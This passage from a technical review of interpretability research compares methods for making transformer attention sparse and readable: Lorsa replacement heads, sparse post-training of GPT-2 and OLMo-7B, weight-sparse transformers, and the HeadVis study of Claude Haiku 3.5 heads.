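Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. This figure was nearly the same whether training started from the original query and key weights (11.2%) or from random ones (11.3%), but freezing the original weights raised it to 12.4%. Lorsa therefore works best with key-query matrices that differ from the ones it is meant to explain.

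The individual heads are often very specific. In Pythia-160M, one performs induction only for the word "you", and others do so only for surnames, for abbreviations or in Italian. In Llama-3.1-8B, six heads identify the two numbers in "36+62=". For the first number, one head responds if it is between 27 and 43, another if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third if it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. For the second number, one head responds if it ends in 2, another if it is from 55 to 99, and a third if it is from 38 to 63, which only 62 satisfies.

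These descriptions concern a head's output, which is the attention weight multiplied by the value. A head that responds to numbers ending in 2 could attend to every number and be selective only through the value. The arithmetic heads are therefore evidence about what the layer moves, and only indirectly about its attention logits.

He and colleagues scored Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M by having GPT-4o describe what activates a head, then use the description to predict the head's activity on other text. They compared these scores with those of sparse autoencoder features, layer by layer. Lorsa did better in 6 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper adds induction heads that match characters instead of whole tokens. Both versions describe a toy transformer in which sparse parts replace every layer.

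About half of the Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M correspond mainly to one original head, a quarter to two, and the rest to three or more. He et al. take this as evidence of attention superposition, in which a function is spread over several heads. In *HeadVis*, an Anthropic study of attention heads, Luger, Kamath et al. (2026) suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are combined. The "you" head does not meet this standard, because it divides almost equally between two original heads that both perform induction.

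Luger and colleagues also note a drawback of rank-one outputs. Copying by induction can move many kinds of information, so a method like Lorsa has to split it into many heads, although it may be better to treat it as a single behaviour.

### Removing connections from a trained model

A replacement layer can always miss something in the original. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, avoid this by retraining the language model until its own attention is sparse. They add a gate G[i,j] to every connection between two tokens, and each gate is open or closed at random:

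probability that G[i,j] = 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−q_i·k_j))

The head multiplies each attention weight by its gate, so a closed gate removes the connection completely, which softmax alone never does. Training then solves

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to CE ≤ τ

where CE is the next-token loss and τ is a limit slightly above the original model's loss. An adjustable multiplier on the loss rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when it is below, so the pressure to close gates grows until accuracy starts to suffer. Draye and colleagues found that an extra term that keeps the predictions close to the original model's made training more stable.

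Adding the same constant to every dot product in a row changes the gates but not the softmax output. If the dot products are 3, 0 and −2, the gates are open with probabilities of 95%, 50% and 12%. Subtracting 5 from all three lowers these probabilities to 12%, 0.7% and 0.1%. A head can therefore close all its gates and output nothing, whereas an ordinary softmax head needs an attention sink to do this. Some of the connections that disappear in training may be sinks that are no longer necessary.

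| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Permitted loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the permitted loss. The increases of 0.02 and 0.04 raise perplexity by about 2% and 4%. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

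In GPT-2, 0.22% is five to nine connections per head in a text of 64 tokens, depending on whether the total includes pairs that the causal mask already hides. Most tokens therefore receive nothing from most heads. A rule that keeps a fixed number of connections for each token could not produce this pattern, because even one per token would make 64. The texts are short, however, so the GPT-2 result does not cover attention over longer distances.

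Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuits that account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. They ranked heads and connections by the effect of replacing each one's activation with its value on an altered prompt, then kept only as many of the top-ranked ones as it took to reach 90%. On a task that repeats a string of letters, the circuit had 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version, most of which showed a clean induction pattern. Across all tasks and both models, circuits in the sparse versions had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

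The large reduction in connections partly follows by construction, since more than 99% of them no longer exist. The drop in the number of heads is more informative, because the penalty depends only on the number of connections, regardless of how many heads they belong to.

Another test in GPT-2 traced how one feature influences another through attention. It took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of this influence in the sparse model than in the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of these five heads responded to features for both "opposite" and "large", which is a plausible reason for the heads to attend to the "large" token.

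### Sparse weights from the start

Draye and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with sparse attention from the start would develop different circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, report an OpenAI experiment that imposed sparsity throughout pretraining, but on the weights rather than on attention. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models. They also limited the share of non-zero activations to about a quarter.

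The models learned to predict Python code. On 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while removing only the circuit severely reduced performance. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability.

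The circuit for closing strings has an unusually simple attention logit. One head uses a single query coordinate, which is a positive constant at the last token, and a single key coordinate, which is large for an opening quotation mark. For this task, the logit is the product of these two coordinates, so the relevant part of the logit table has rank one. A separate value coordinate records whether the mark was single or double.

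Sparse weights can make a head readable even when its attention is spread evenly, as in another circuit, which counts how deeply a list is nested. One head, whose queries are close to zero, averages an "open bracket" signal over the entire text. A later head compares this average with an attention sink and responds only if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake.

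*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, names unstable training and scale as the main limitations of weight-sparse models. For attention-sparse models, it names the need to fine-tune a pretrained model, which also raises the question of what the fine-tuned model reveals about the original.

### Whether the original model was already sparse

A 7-billion-parameter model can lose more than 99% of its attention connections while its loss rises by only 0.04. This is good evidence that most of the connections are unnecessary for predicting text, since some setting of the weights predicts almost as well with very few of them. Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in attention is redundant. This is plausible because softmax attention is naturally concentrated, so many of the removed connections probably already carried little weight.

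The connections that survive don't necessarily show which ones the original model relied on. Suppose a text mentions Mary three times and a head has to copy her name. The original head might give each mention a third of its attention, while the sparse head attends only to the first. Both heads output the same name on ordinary text, so removing the other two connections doesn't raise the loss. But if we change the first mention to Anna, the original head's output is still two-thirds Mary, while the sparse head's output is entirely Anna.

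Draye and colleagues found that keeping only a trained model's highest-scoring connections, without further training, broke its performance. The original model therefore depended on connections that the retrained one can do without, which suggests that retraining does change the computation.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that a replacement layer such as a transcoder can predict the original layer's output well by using shortcuts or memorised patterns instead of the original mechanism. Such an explanation may fail on unfamiliar data. Lorsa tends to learn new key-query matrices, which is a reason to take the warning seriously for attention too.

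Three checks could show whether sparse training removes connections the original model didn't need or reorganises how the model computes. One is to apply the sparse model's gates to the original weights with no further training. If the loss stays low, the original model needed only those connections. Another is to repeat the sparse training from different random seeds and see whether the same connections survive. A third is to change both models' inputs in the same way, as in the example with Mary and Anna, and compare how their attention and answers change.

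Gao and colleagues ran a test of the last kind. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. They then changed the single coordinate of the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

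This is causal evidence that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in corresponding ways. It is preliminary because it covers only two tasks in a four-layer model, and training explicitly pushed the sparse model to match the dense one. The evidence that sparse models without bridges resemble dense models is much weaker. Both kinds of model predict roughly the same tokens well and the same tokens poorly, but this could be true even if their circuits were very different.

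### One head on many kinds of text

Most of these comparisons use a handful of tasks, but a head can behave differently on others. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that displays a head's attention over a broad sample of text, and used it to examine heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model.

Earlier work had identified one head as the part that selects the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also responded when the model was about to name a sentiment or the next speaker in a dialogue. In each case it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant, though with different features. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour that may need a high-rank key-query matrix. A replacement layer made of rank-one pieces would split this behaviour into parts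 and could make it harder to understand.

A list of the tokens that a head connects can also be misleading. Another head tends to attend between a place and something that does not belong with it. In 185 test sentences that incorrectly listed five cities as being in the same country, the head attended most from the country to the one foreign city 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Sparse attention would make this connection easier to find, but a researcher would still have to examine the features behind it.

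A third head was known to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also connects the pieces of long words and the two pieces of a year, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Reading the examples did not reveal exactly which years the head responds to. Luger and colleagues tested one year after another and found that it attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

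They propose this head as a test for methods that split attention into simpler parts. A successful method should find three heads that each perform one of the behaviours and together reproduce the original head's output.
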